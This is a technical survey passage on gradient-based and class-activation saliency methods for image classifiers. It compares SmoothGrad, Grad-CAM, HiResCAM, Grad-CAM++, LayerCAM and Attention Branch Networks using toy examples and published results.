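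In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues attributed such swings to the structure of ReLU networks. They fed networks 256 evenly spaced numbers, one at a time, and plotted the gradient at each. The gradient changed gradually in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one input was practically useless for predicting the gradient at the next.

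The correlation between two inputs' gradients falls with depth because the inputs share a smaller fraction of their active paths. A gradient reaches the input along every path whose ReLUs are all on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that, for a typical pair of inputs, each input turns on half the units in each layer and a quarter are on for both. So only half the units that are on for one input are also on for the other, and each further layer halves the share of paths the two inputs have in common. The correlation therefore falls as 1/2^L over L layers, to about 0.001 after ten. In residual networks such as ResNet, it falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L with suitable normalization, because skip connections let the signal bypass the ReLUs.

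Shattering is a good explanation of why gradients can be erratic, but it may not explain why the maps of trained classifiers are noisy. The proofs concern fully connected networks with random initial weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to lessen during training. They also compare gradients at different inputs, whereas the noise in a heatmap is variation between neighboring pixels of one input. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025), Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues connect these two kinds of variation. They argue that when neighboring pixels are strongly correlated, as in photographs, abrupt changes in the function a network computes appear as fine-grained variation across the gradient map. Their experiments on trained networks only partly fit the shattering explanation. Depth made little difference, skip connections had a slight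 effect, and batch normalization, which rescales responses during training, made the maps considerably grainier.

### SmoothGrad

If the gradient at one exact image is erratic, an average over nearby images should be steadier. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image n times, computes a gradient map M_c for each copy and averages them:

SmoothGrad_c(x) = (1/n) Σ_k M_c(x + ε_k)

Each ε_k is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. A map takes n forward and n backward passes. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking results with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. They judged the maps by eye because they had no ground truth to compare them with.

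*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes SmoothGrad's average more exactly. If the gradients keep their signs, the average estimates the gradient of the network's score blurred by the same noise. Taking absolute values before averaging gives a map that is not the gradient of any blurred model. For example, if a pixel's gradient is +1 in half the noisy copies and −1 in the other half, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 1. The pixel is therefore invisible or bright depending on which average is used, and papers don't always report this.

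SmoothGrad's blurring does little to fix saturation. In the one-ReLU example at x = 2, with σ = 0.4 (20% of a range from 0 to 2), only about 0.6% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the gradient is nonzero. SmoothGrad therefore returns about 0.006, compared with 1 for integrated gradients. The noise can also do harm by pushing pixels outside the valid range. A black pixel is at the bottom of that range, so half its noisy copies have values that no real image contains. *AdaptGrad* (2024) traces part of the remaining static to such samples and puts their share as high as 12.62%.

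### Does the noise belong to the method or to the network?

Smilkov and colleagues did not settle the question, but they suspected that the swings were essentially meaningless. If so, averaging them away loses nothing. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue instead that the grain in the map reflects the network's reliance on fine detail, and that SmoothGrad hides this reliance by explaining a smoother version of the network.

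Their main evidence comes from changing the network and keeping the map method the same. They trained small convolutional networks on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet, with either the ReLU or a version of it with a rounded corner. They measured the average spatial frequency of the maps, which is higher for grainier ones. The plain gradient scored 0.390 with the ReLU and 0.202 with the rounded version. SmoothGrad on the ReLU network scored 0.286, so replacing the activation function reduced the graininess more than SmoothGrad's averaging did.

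This shows convincingly that the network is a cause of the noise, but it is weaker evidence that the noisy pixels matter to the decision. Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at 60% validation accuracy to keep the comparison fair, so these were not strong classifiers. When they trained without that limit, the smoother networks were less accurate, as one would expect if fine detail helps. But they also say that ReLU networks benefit from better-established ways of setting the initial weights. Their measure of unfaithfulness is the change in average frequency relative to the plain gradient, so the plain gradient gets a perfect score by definition.

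*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) takes an older position between these two. It attributes the noise to the network, which fails to filter out irrelevant features in the forward pass, but it changes the saliency method, removing small contributions at each layer of the backward pass.

Training also affects the noise. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the network learns to withstand small input changes designed to cause errors. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training made the plain gradient maps much more concentrated, raising them from 0.49 to 0.68 on an index where higher means fewer highlighted pixels. The maps also became less stable in one respect, since they could change while the network's outputs barely did. Blurring the network's feature maps during training recovered some of that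 stability. Adversarial training also sharply reduced accuracy, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette.

Much of the disagreement depends on what someone wants to know. A plain gradient is an exact derivative, so the grain is a real property of the function, and the gradient correctly predicts how the score reacts to a minute change in a pixel. The grain is mostly a nuisance when looking for the regions behind a label, because in Smilkov and colleagues' experiment the gradient varied widely while the label stayed the same. It is still unknown whether the scattered pixels also carry evidence that the network uses. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) calls the matter uncertain but still applies SmoothGrad with about 50 copies.

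### How the pixel methods fare on current networks

How much smoothing helps depends heavily on the network. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that SmoothGrad lowered the average frequency of gradient maps from 0.263 to 0.247 on a ResNet-50, but only from 0.222 to 0.221 on a vision transformer. The transformer's maps were less grainy to begin with, so SmoothGrad had little grain to remove.

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues found a similar pattern in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, which ranked 11 methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images using six measures of faithfulness, localization and robustness. SmoothGrad ranked first overall on ResNet-50 but near the bottom on the transformer ViT-Base. With ResNet-50, plain gradients did poorly on ImageNet but ranked second overall because of their results on the medical images. Integrated gradients, at 50 steps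 per map, ranked in the lower half on both networks. Average ranks over such different measures are crude, and the study covers only correctly classified images. Still, the results don't support using one pixel method everywhere.

Pixel gradients no longer perform best on tests that hide or reveal parts of the image. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that search methods do, by masking combinations of regions and keeping those that change the class score most. These methods directly optimize something close to what the tests measure, so part of their lead is to be expected. They also need far more computation. A basic greedy search over 64 regions takes about 2,000 forward passes, whereas a plain gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass.

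## Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM: two ways to weight the same feature maps

Pixel-level methods carry the gradient back to the image, whereas CAM and Grad-CAM work at the last convolutional layer. That layer has a coarse grid but is only a few steps from the class score. Both methods compute a weighted sum of the layer's feature maps, with one weight per channel. CAM takes the weights from the network's final layer, and Grad-CAM computes them with a backward pass. On many common networks the two sets of weights are proportional, so the maps are the same.

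### The CAM derivation

Zhou and colleagues derived CAM for networks that end in GAP and one fully connected layer. Let A_ij^k be the response of channel k at position (i, j), and let Z be the number of positions. The class score is then

S_c = Σ_k w_k^c × (1/Z) Σ_ij A_ij^k

The order of the two sums doesn't matter, so the weights can move inside the sum over positions:

S_c = (1/Z) Σ_ij M_c(i, j), where M_c(i, j) = Σ_k w_k^c A_ij^k

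The grid M_c is the class activation map. Its mean is exactly the class score, so each cell shows how much its position adds to or subtracts from the score.

In the toy network, the weights for "cat" are 2 and −1, which gives the map 2 × A1 − A2 = [[8, 0], [0, −2]]. The mean of this map is the score for cat, 6/4 = 1.5. The weights for "dog" give [[−4, 0], [0, 6]], whose mean is 0.5. The top left of the image counts for cat and against dog, while the bottom right counts for dog and against cat. Zhou and colleagues show the same effect on a photograph of a domed building, where the map for "dome" covers the round upper part and the map for "palace" covers the flat part below.

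The derivation depends on average pooling. With max pooling, each channel would pass on only its strongest response, and the mean of M_c would no longer equal the score. Zhou and colleagues also argue that average pooling trains the network to respond to the whole object, because every low response lowers the mean, whereas with max pooling one strong response is enough for a high output. A bias in the final layer would add a constant to the score that can't be assigned to any position. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero because it had little or no effect on accuracy.

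### The Grad-CAM formula

A network that ends in several fully connected layers has no single weight linking a channel to a class, which is why CAM requires retraining there. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided this by deriving a weight for each channel from the gradient:

α_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A_ij^k

L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c A^k)

Grad-CAM backpropagates the class score to the chosen feature maps, which gives one gradient per response. It averages the gradients over each feature map to get the weight of that channel. It then sums the weighted feature maps and applies a ReLU, which sets negative cells to zero.

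If every response in feature map k rises by the same tiny amount, the score changes by Z × α_k^c times that amount. Grad-CAM's weight α_k^c therefore measures the effect of raising the whole feature map evenly.

Grad-CAM can explain any differentiable output, such as a word in a caption or the answer to a question about an image. Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to find a bias in a classifier that distinguished doctors from nurses. The maps highlighted people's faces and hairstyles, which suggested that the classifier had learned a gender stereotype from its training images. After they balanced the images and retrained the classifier, the maps highlighted features such as white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves, and the classifier did well on a balanced test set.

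### Why the maps coincide on a GAP network

When a network ends in GAP and a linear layer, raising a single response A_ij^k by a small amount δ raises the channel's mean by δ/Z, and so raises the score by w_k^c δ/Z. This gives

∂S_c/∂A_ij^k = w_k^c / Z

at every position. The average of Z equal numbers is that same number, so α_k^c = w_k^c / Z. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM map is

Σ_k α_k^c A^k = (1/Z) Σ_k w_k^c A^k = M_c / Z

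In the toy network Z is 4, so the gradients for cat are 0.5 at every position of channel 1 and −0.25 at every position of channel 2. The map is 0.5 × A1 − 0.25 × A2 = [[2, 0], [0, −0.5]], one quarter of the CAM. (If GAP is a sum rather than a mean, as in Zhou and colleagues' formula, the factor disappears altogether.)

Scaling for display removes the constant factor, but it can also make the two maps look different, because Grad-CAM includes a ReLU and the original CAM does not. Min-max scaling turns the unclipped cat map into [[1, 0.2], [0.2, 0]] and the clipped one into [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. The two cells with no evidence are therefore faintly colored in the CAM map and blank in the Grad-CAM map.

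ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet all have the ending that CAM requires. For these networks, the gradient-based and response-based methods compute the same explanation in different ways, so neither can be more faithful or localize better if both use the last convolutional layer and the same display settings. Published comparisons can obscure this. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM on an ordinary VGG-16 with CAM on a VGG-16 rebuilt to end in GAP, so any difference in their results could come from the networks rather than the methods.

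The equality also requires taking the gradient of the class score. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, report that some implementations use the probability after the softmax instead. With two classes, the gradient of cat's probability is proportional to the gradient of cat's score minus the gradient of dog's. In the toy network, the channel weights become proportional to 2 − (−1) = 3 and −1 − 3 = −4, and the map becomes proportional to [[12, 0], [0, −8]]. The negative cell is now two thirds as strong as the positive one, up from a quarter. This is a reasonable map of what separates cat from dog, but not of the evidence for cat alone. Eshghi and colleagues describe Finer-CAM, a method that deliberately makes such a comparison to explain why one class scores higher than a similar one.

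### Where averaging the gradient fails

Suppose a network has one feature map, [[3, 0], [0, 1]], and no GAP. A fully connected layer reads the four positions with the weights [[1, 0], [0, −1]], so the score is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2. The gradient at each position is the weight there. These gradients average 0, so Grad-CAM multiplies the feature map by 0 and returns a blank map, even though the score is 2. Raising the whole feature map evenly would leave the score unchanged, because the gain from the top left would cancel the loss from the bottom right.

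Multiplying each response by its own gradient gives [[3, 0], [0, −1]]. The cells add up to the score, and each has the right sign.

Averaging can also highlight a position that has no effect on the score. With the weights [[1, 0], [0, 0]], only the top-left position affects the score. The average gradient is 0.25, so Grad-CAM returns [[0.75, 0], [0, 0.25]], which gives the bottom-right position a third of the peak value.

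Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this flaw and proposed the elementwise product as the remedy:

HiResCAM_c = Σ_k (∂S_c/∂A^k) ⊙ A^k

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying position by position. If one fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer, the gradients are that layer's weights, and the products are the terms the network adds up to get the score, so the map's values sum to the score minus the bias. On a network with GAP, HiResCAM gives the CAM divided by Z, so all three methods agree.

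This guarantee does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers after the feature maps, because there the gradient describes only small changes around the current responses. HiResCAM is gradient × input applied to the feature maps instead of the pixels, so it has the same problem with saturation.

Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 on photographs of 20 kinds of object. They left out GAP so that HiResCAM and Grad-CAM would produce different maps, then measured each map's distance from a reference map of the locations the network used. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class, but this adds nothing to the proof, because the reference is the same product that HiResCAM computes. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the reference for every class.

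They also had 42 crowd workers compare Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on 250 pairs of maps. Grad-CAM's highlighted area usually looked larger and rounder. For dogs, workers judged Grad-CAM's area larger 71% of the time and HiResCAM's larger 14% of the time, but for potted plants the figures were 22% and 68%. Workers also tended to judge Grad-CAM's maps more focused on the object, which could easily be mistaken for a sign of quality. In example chest CT scans, Grad-CAM marked the heart and body wall for findings in the lungs, whereas HiResCAM marked the lungs.

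The flaw affects fewer networks than the title's advice suggests. If GAP comes straight after the feature maps, the score depends on each map only through its mean, so the gradient is the same at every position in a channel, even if several nonlinear layers follow the GAP. Averaging the gradient therefore loses nothing, and Grad-CAM equals HiResCAM. If the layers after the GAP are nonlinear, however, the values in either method's map need not sum to the score.

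*A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) reports that the two methods produce strikingly similar maps on MobileNetV2 and attributes this to the small 7×7 grid. Global average pooling (GAP) is a more likely reason. The standard MobileNetV2 applies GAP to its last feature maps before classifying, which would make the two methods' maps identical on a grid of any size.

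Object detectors are a better case for the elementwise product. *On Thin Ice* (2025) uses HiResCAM to explain detections in aerial photographs, where the animals are often small, faint or partly hidden. A detector scores one box at a time, so most of the grid has little influence on a given score. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions, which mixes the few relevant ones with many irrelevant ones, and then applies the result to the entire image.

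### Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and other weightings

Most other methods in this family keep the feature maps and change the weights. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, wanted to correct two shortcomings of Grad-CAM, which located objects less well when an image contained several of the same class and often covered only part of a single object. They blamed the plain average of the gradients, and illustrated the problem with three feature maps of 80 cells, in which an object's features switch on 15, 4 and 2 cells. The responses and gradients are 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the feature with the smallest footprint nearly vanishes from the map even though each of its cells matters just as much. Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

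w_k^c = Σ_ij α_ij × ReLU(g_ij)

Here g_ij is the gradient of the class score at position (i, j) of feature map k. The coefficients α_ij come from second and third derivatives of the exponential of the score. For the usual ReLU networks the expression simplifies, wherever the gradient isn't zero, to

α_ij = 1 / (2 + g_ij × Σ_ab A_ab^k)

In the example, the formula gives the three feature maps weights of 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or about 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. This brings the weights much closer together, though they are still unequal.

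Real networks rarely produce gradients this large, and with smaller gradients the correction disappears. Lerma and Lucas ran 10,000 images through a VGG-16 and found that the term added to 2 in the denominator is usually tiny. For one sample image, most values of α lay between 0.48 and 0.53. If α is ½ everywhere, the weights in the example become 7.5, 2 and 1, the same proportions as Grad-CAM's. The method then reduces to Grad-CAM with the negative gradients removed. The rare exceptions are numerical accidents. When the denominator came close to zero, α reached values as extreme as −1.4 million.

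Lerma and Lucas also object to the derivation. It starts from one equation per class with many unknown coefficients, so there are infinitely many solutions. It then differentiates as if the coefficients were constants, although they depend on the responses. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving αx = x² by differentiating both sides and concluding that α = 2x.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues nevertheless got better results with Grad-CAM++ than with Grad-CAM. When they multiplied ImageNet images by the maps and ran the dimmed images through VGG-16, the network's confidence fell by 36.84% on average with Grad-CAM++ and by 46.56% with Grad-CAM. A broader map leaves more of the image visible, which may account for part of the gain. Lerma and Lucas attribute the advantage to using only positive gradients, and point out that Chattopadhyay and colleagues' results were considerably worse without that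 restriction.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted maps from earlier layers, whose finer grids could locate objects more precisely. Selvaraju and colleagues had found that Grad-CAM gets worse there. LayerCAM weights each response by the gradient at its own position and ignores negative gradients. *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022), which applies the method to audio, writes it as

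LayerCAM_c(i, j) = ReLU(Σ_k ReLU(∂S_c/∂A_ij^k) × A_ij^k)

New weightings keep appearing. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) describes SSG-CAM, which smooths the gradients and adds a second-order term, and the older XGrad-CAM, which derives its weights from two axioms. XGrad-CAM averages the gradients over a feature map but gives more say to positions with larger responses. In the example with the feature map [[3, 0], [0, 1]], its weight is (3 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 4 = 0.5. The methods compare as follows on that example, where the score is 2 and the gradients are [[1, 0], [0, −1]]:

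| Method | What multiplies the responses | Map before the final ReLU | Sum of the map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 0 everywhere | [[0, 0], [0, 0]] | 0 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1/6 everywhere | [[0.5, 0], [0, 0.17]] | 0.67 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.5 everywhere | [[1.5, 0], [0, 0.5]] | 2 |
| LayerCAM | The gradient at each position, if positive | [[3, 0], [0, 0]] | 3 |
| HiResCAM | The gradient at each position | [[3, 0], [0, −1]] | 2 |

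XGrad-CAM gives the correct total, but like Grad-CAM++ it shows the bottom-right position as evidence for the class when it is evidence against it. No single weight per channel could avoid this error, because the two positions need opposite signs.

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested the problem on a trained network that provably cannot use part of the image. They modified a VGG-16 so that its last feature maps were 14×14, and fixed at zero all the next layer's weights on the bottom nine rows. As a result, the lowest 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, could not affect the output. After training on ImageNet, the network had a top-5 accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 90.4% without this restriction. Each test image showed two animals of the same class, one of them in the part the network could not use.

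A test on 100 images, each spliced from two photographs, measured how much of each map lay in the dead zone, with 100 meaning the whole map. Grad-CAM scored 22.7, XGrad-CAM 23.8, Grad-CAM++ 28.8 and HiResCAM 0. LayerCAM was not tested, but it would also score 0 because the gradient is zero in the dead zone. As a group, the response-based methods did no better than Grad-CAM, with Score-CAM at 19.9, Ablation-CAM at 21.0 and Eigen-CAM at 51.7. All of these apply one weight to a whole feature map, which matters more here than whether the weight comes from a gradient.

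Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that, in a small untrained network with the lower half blocked and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive wherever the image has any content. This is weaker evidence than the result from the trained network, because the untrained network's random weights are symmetric around zero. The weighted sum is therefore negative as often as it is positive, and Grad-CAM's average is above zero only because the ReLU sets the negative sums to zero.

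### What the ReLU discards

Selvaraju and colleagues added the final ReLU to show only features that raise the class score. They expected negative regions to belong to other classes, as in the toy network, where the cell that lowers the cat score is the one that raises the dog score. Removing the ReLU raised their error in locating the main object from 59.65% to 74.98%, which is a good reason to keep it when the aim is to find objects.

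The clipped map is an incomplete explanation of the score. The cat map [[8, 0], [0, −2]] becomes [[8, 0], [0, 0]], whose mean is 2 instead of 1.5. A map of [[8, 0], [0, −7]] would produce the same picture with a score of only 0.25. A user might therefore see the same heatmap for a confident prediction and a doubtful one. A blank map can mean that every region counted against the class, or that the gradients canceled out, as in the earlier example with a score of 2.

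Reversing the sign of the gradients recovers the part that the ReLU removed. Selvaraju and colleagues do this in a later version of their paper to show regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. For cat in the toy network, this gives [[0, 0], [0, 0.5]].

Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM discard more, because they also set negative gradients to zero before adding up the channels. Suppose one channel contributes +1 to the score in a cell and another contributes −3. HiResCAM sums them to −2, and the final ReLU leaves the cell blank. LayerCAM drops the −3 first and colors the cell with the +1, even though the cell as a whole lowers the score. This clipping can also make both methods differ from CAM, even on a network that ends in GAP and a linear layer.

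### How much of the image affects each cell

All of these maps have a weakness in their last step, which stretches the grid over the photograph. This step assumes that the patch a cell covers on the heatmap roughly matches the cell's receptive field, the region of the image that can affect its value. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls this assumption "a huge leap of trust", because in a deep network the receptive field is far larger than the patch.

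*Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022) gives a formula for the size of the feature map in networks without padding, the border of extra values that many networks add around their feature maps. If each cell has a K×K receptive field and neighboring fields are S pixels apart, an image H pixels high yields ⌊(H − K)/S⌋ + 1 rows of cells. A 224×224 image with K = 200 and S = 8 yields a 4×4 grid. Each cell depends on a region that covers about 80% of the image but occupies only one sixteenth of the heatmap. Even the cells in opposite corners share 77% of their receptive fields. Padding breaks the exact correspondence between cells and regions.

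The proofs for CAM and HiResCAM therefore apply to cells, not pixels. The difference can be large, as in the blocked network of Taimeskhanov and colleagues. HiResCAM correctly gave zero to the nine blocked rows of the grid, and upsampling turned them into a blank area covering 61% of the image. Only 24% of the image had no influence on the score. The other 37% was blank on the map even though its pixels could still change the score through cells higher in the grid.

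The correspondence may often be good enough. Convolutions keep the layout of the image, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* relies on this to defend CAM. Pixels near the center of a receptive field also usually have the most influence. *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) therefore spreads each cell's value over the image as a two-dimensional bell curve, shaped to match the region that actually affects the cell. This is more defensible than bilinear interpolation, but a fixed curve can't show which pixels inside the region mattered in a particular photograph.

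Selvaraju and colleagues tried to add such detail with Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the upsampled map by a guided backpropagation map of the same image. The result has sharp outlines and is specific to the class. However, the outlines come from guided backpropagation, whose maps barely depend on the trained weights, so the outlines are poor evidence of which pixels the network used.

LayerCAM allows the map to be taken from an earlier layer, which deals with the problem more directly because receptive fields are smaller there. However, more nonlinear layers then lie between the map and the score, so the map's cells no longer have to add up to the score.

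## Retraining: networks altered to produce their own map

CAM works on an unmodified ResNet, but using it on VGG-16 requires replacing the fully connected layers with GAP and one linear layer. This removes a large part of the network. The first fully connected layer has 4,096 units, each with a separate weight for every one of the 25,088 values in the last feature maps (a 7×7 grid with 512 channels), and a second layer of 4,096 units follows before the class scores.

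### What the new ending costs in accuracy

Zhou and colleagues rebuilt three networks in this way. They cut off the last layers, added a convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, GAP and a linear layer, and fine-tuned the result on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images. Fukui and colleagues later made the same comparison with newer networks. The top-1 errors on ImageNet were:

| Network | Original | With CAM ending | Change in points | Measured by |
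| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 42.6% | 51.1% | +8.5 | Zhou and colleagues |
| AlexNet, two convolutional layers added before GAP | 42.6% | 44.9% | +2.3 | Zhou and colleagues |
| VGG | 31.2% | 33.4% | +2.2 | Zhou and colleagues |
| GoogLeNet | 31.9% | 35.0% | +3.1 | Zhou and colleagues |
| VGG-16 with batch normalization | 26.24% | 27.42% | +1.18 | Fukui and colleagues |
| ResNet-152 | 22.19% | 22.11% | −0.08 | Fukui and colleagues |

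AlexNet lost the most accuracy, and adding two convolutional layers recovered most of the loss. This suggests that much of the drop came from removing useful layers rather than from the pooling itself.

The GoogLeNet figure reflects a choice to make the map finer, since CAM would have worked on the original network, which already ended in GAP. Zhou and colleagues removed some of its later layers to enlarge the grid from 7×7 to 14×14. This lowered the top-5 error in locating objects from 49.34% to 43.00%, but also reduced classification accuracy somewhat. Fukui and colleagues also kept a finer grid in their ResNet-152, with no apparent loss of accuracy. The difference of 0.08 points is 40 of the 50,000 validation images, too few to count as an improvement.

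### The Attention Branch Network, step by step

Fukui and colleagues wanted a response-based map without the loss of accuracy. Their Attention Branch Network (ABN) keeps the original classifier's ending and puts the CAM-style ending on a side branch. The branch's map then changes what the main path receives. For a problem with K classes, an image passes through these steps:

1. The feature extractor, which consists of the earlier layers of an ordinary network, turns the image into feature maps g.
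2. The attention branch passes g through more convolutional layers, without shrinking the grid, and then through a 1×1 convolution with K output channels. This gives one map per class.
3. GAP averages each class map, and a softmax turns the K averages into probabilities. The branch is therefore a classifier in its own right, with its own training loss, L_att.
4. Another 1×1 convolution, with a single output channel, merges the K class maps into one. A sigmoid function squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the attention map M.
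5. The network reweights every channel c of the original feature maps by the rule g′_c = (1 + M) · g_c, position by position.
6. The perception branch, which consists of the remaining layers of the ordinary network, computes the final class probabilities from g′. Its loss is L_per.

Training minimizes the sum L = L_att + L_per, and the gradients of both losses reach the feature extractor.

The 1×1 convolution in the attention branch makes the map available during training. It applies the class weights at every position before pooling, whereas CAM takes them from the final layer of a trained network.

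The toy network's class maps are [[8, 0], [0, −2]] for cat and [[−4, 0], [0, 6]] for dog. If the merging convolution weights each by 0.5, their sum is [[2, 0], [0, 2]], and the sigmoid turns this into M = [[0.88, 0.5], [0.5, 0.88]]. Reweighting raises the response of 4 in the top left to 7.52 and the response of 2 in the bottom right to 3.76. M gives the evidence for cat and the evidence for dog the same emphasis, so it doesn't show which class each location supports.

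L_att trains the class maps so that their averages classify the image correctly. The merging convolution isn't used to compute those averages, so only L_per trains it. M is therefore trained only to help the perception branch classify the image, and neither loss measures whether M marks the regions that the final label depends on.

Fukui and colleagues trained the multi-task version, which skips the merging, to recognize 40 facial attributes, such as a beard or an earring. Its average accuracy was 91.07%, compared with 90.69% for the ResNet-101 it was built on.

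### How much the map helps classification

ABN lowered the ImageNet error of ResNet-152 from 22.19% to 21.37%. For VGG-16 with batch normalization, where the CAM ending had raised the error, ABN lowered it to 25.55%. Fukui and colleagues also tested a simpler reweighting rule, M · g, on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes:

| Network | Error without a map | M · g | (1 + M) · g |
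| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 | 31.47% | 30.61% | 30.46% |
| ResNet-32 | 30.13% | 28.34% | 27.91% |
| ResNet-44 | 25.90% | 24.83% | 25.59% |
| ResNet-56 | 25.61% | 24.22% | 24.07% |
| ResNet-110 | 24.14% | 23.28% | 22.82% |

They chose (1 + M) · g, which was better at four of the five depths. Averaged over the five networks, the two rules differ in accuracy by only 0.09 points, and both beat the original networks by more than a point. However, the choice of rule greatly changes what the map means.

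The gain in accuracy is weak evidence that the attention map itself helps, because the branch makes the network much larger. *LFI-CAM* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2021) reports that adding ABN to ResNet-50 increased the number of weights from 23.25 million to 43.58 million and reduced the error from 23.87% to 23.1%. An ordinary ResNet-101, with 42.51 million weights and no map, had an error of 22.63%, so making the network deeper improved accuracy more than adding the branch did. The extra loss on the feature extractor may also help, whatever the map looks like.

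Other groups found smaller gains for ResNet-152 than the original 0.82 points. Lee and colleagues measured a drop in error from 21.69% to 21.4%, and Bai and Kawahara (2024), in *MANet*, measured one from 22.24% to 21.82%. ABN seems to avoid the loss of accuracy caused by a CAM ending and to add a modest improvement.

Fukui and colleagues compared the maps themselves only by eye. On a few ImageNet photographs, ABN, CAM and Grad-CAM highlighted similar regions. In one picture of an Australian terrier and a seat belt, they judged that ABN succeeded and CAM and Grad-CAM failed, because ABN's map highlighted both objects. This is reasonable if the map is meant to find objects. But an explanation of the label "seat belt" should separate the evidence for the seat belt from the evidence for the dog, and ABN's single map can't do that.

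### Maps that change between training runs

Lee and colleagues noticed that ABN could produce very different maps for the same image after small changes to the training settings. To measure this, they trained six networks on the same data with learning rates from 0.07 to 0.12. They took the most accurate network as the reference and compared its highlighted regions with those of the other five, using intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. On three datasets with two or ten classes, the average overlap was about 30% for ABN's maps and 60% or more for those of LFI-CAM, the network they proposed instead.

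These percentages depend on the size of the regions. Two regions placed at random have an expected overlap of roughly a third if each covers half the image, and 60% if each covers three quarters. A result of 30% could therefore be close to chance, and a larger highlighted area would raise the score without making the maps any more consistent in a useful sense. (Lee and colleagues describe LFI-CAM's maps as tighter than ABN's, so size is probably not the main reason for its better score.)

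The maps came from six different networks, which may have learned to rely on different features. If so, faithful maps of them should differ, and the overlap test can't rule this out. A simpler explanation lies in ABN's design. Many ways of merging the class maps may work about equally well for the perception branch, so small changes in training could decide between them. Lee and colleagues suspected this too. They also blamed the small number of class maps, since a network for cats and dogs has only two to merge.

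Bai and Kawahara ran a similar test with ResNet-50 and again found ABN's maps less consistent than those of their own network. One of their datasets was ImageNet, where ABN merges 1,000 class maps, so a shortage of classes can't be the whole cause of the inconsistency.

LFI-CAM constrains the attention map more tightly, making it a weighted sum of the last feature maps followed by a ReLU, as in Grad-CAM. An added network computes one weight per channel from these feature maps after each map is multiplied by a small gray copy of the image. The main network then applies the attention map using ABN's (1 + M) rule. LFI-CAM lowered ResNet-18's ImageNet error from 30.24% to 27.75%, a larger reduction than ABN's, but slightly raised ResNet-152's, from 21.69% to 21.95%. MANet keeps ABN's merging step but first refines the feature maps with two attention modules, one for channels and one for positions.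 It lowered ResNet-50's error from 24.56% to 22.66%, compared with 23.14% for ABN.

Both reports of instability come from groups proposing a replacement for ABN, though their agreement makes the problem credible. More stable maps aren't necessarily more faithful, since a map that always highlighted the center of the image would score 100% on the overlap test.

### A branch attached to a frozen network

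Maruyama and colleagues attached a branch to a frozen deep Q-network for robot navigation. A deep Q-network learns by trial and error to estimate the future reward of each action, then takes the action with the highest estimate. This one can move the robot forward, turn it left or turn it right.

A Q-network learns from rewards, not correct labels, so the network's own choices serve as labels for training an attention branch. GAP turns the branch's three action maps into its prediction, and the average of the three maps is the attention map. Averaging can hide evidence, as in the toy network, because an obstacle's evidence for turning left and against turning right may nearly cancel out.

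This map may explain the branch's prediction rather than the Q-network's decision. The two share the frozen convolutional layers, but the Q-network then chooses the action with its own fully connected layers, and the branch predicts that action with separate layers. The branch has to reach the same answer, but it can use different evidence. Suppose that, in the training images, a chair on the right usually appears with a gap on the left. The Q-network might turn left because of the chair, while the branch predicts "left" from the gap. The two would agree on nearly every image, but the map would highlight the gap instead of the chair.

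Maruyama and colleagues offer some evidence that the map depends on the robot's situation. They kept the image the same and changed the direction of the next waypoint, and the map highlighted furniture on whichever side the waypoint was. However, the waypoint enters the network in the layers that both paths share, so the branch could respond to it without using it as the Q-network does.

Their numerical test also measures the branch rather than the Q-network. They removed or restored pixels in the order given by the map and recorded how often the branch still predicted the Q-network's original action. The map did better than a random order and VisualBackProp, so it contains information about the branch. A test of the robot's own decision would feed the altered images to the frozen Q-network and record whether its action changed.

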